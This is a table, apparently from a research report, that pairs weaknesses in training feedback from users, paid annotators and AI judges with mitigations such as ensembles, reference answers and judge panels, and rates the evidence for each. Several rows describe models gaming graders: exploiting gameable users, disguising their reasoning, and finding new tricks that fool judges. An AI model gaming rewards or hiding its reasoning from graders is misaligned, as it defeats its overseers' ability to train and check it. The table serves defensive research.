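| Users rate advice before they know the outcome | Hindsight feedback | Users | Moderate: a test with 200 people, but simulated training ratings |
| Users reward what pleases them | Ratings used as flags or to rank acceptable answers | Users | Weak: Meta ranks with them, but the benefit is uncertain |
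| The policy can identify gameable users | Withholding profiles and memory during training | Users | Untested in training; other clues remain |
| Annotators lack time to find errors | AI critiques | Paid annotators | Moderate for code; annotators may rely on them too much |
| Annotators can't see the relevant facts | Documents, tool logs and code execution | Paid annotators | Strong in theory; little direct testing with annotators |
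| Annotators lack knowledge | Experts with enough time | Paid annotators | Plausible; expertise alone doesn't overcome short time limits |
| Cheap review misses lies | Lie detectors that direct careful review | Paid annotators | Moderate, with simulated labellers; sensitive to a change of data |
| Labels contain too few false claims | Balancing the comparisons | Users and paid annotators | Untested |
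| The judge favours a position | Swapping the order | AI judges | Sound for measurement; little use against gaming |
| Raters or judges favour length | Filtering or balancing by length | All three | Mixed; other biases can take its place |
| The rubric rewards agreement | Testing the wording before training | AI judges | Moderate evidence of the cause, from one small model; small effect |
| One judge has exploitable flaws | A panel from different model families | AI judges | Plausible; fails if the judges share the flaw |
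| The judge accepts worthless answers | Reference answers, programs and rules | AI judges | Good for maths; limited elsewhere |
| Training finds new flaws | Repairing the judge during training | AI judges | Weak: new tricks appeared in all four test runs |
| AI judges share a flaw | Human spot checks | AI judges | Moderate: people caught a trick that fooled two judges; rare tricks escape |
| The model learns to disguise its reasoning | Hiding the reasoning from graders | AI judges | Some experimental support; doesn't improve the verdicts |
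| Training pushes too far | Limiting divergence | All three | Mixed; a poor defence against targeting |
| The reward model makes mistakes | Ensembles | All three, where there is a reward model | Moderate: reduces hacking but leaves shared errors |
| One source has a strong bias | Mixing sources | All three | Mixed; depends on the weights and on covering the same situations |
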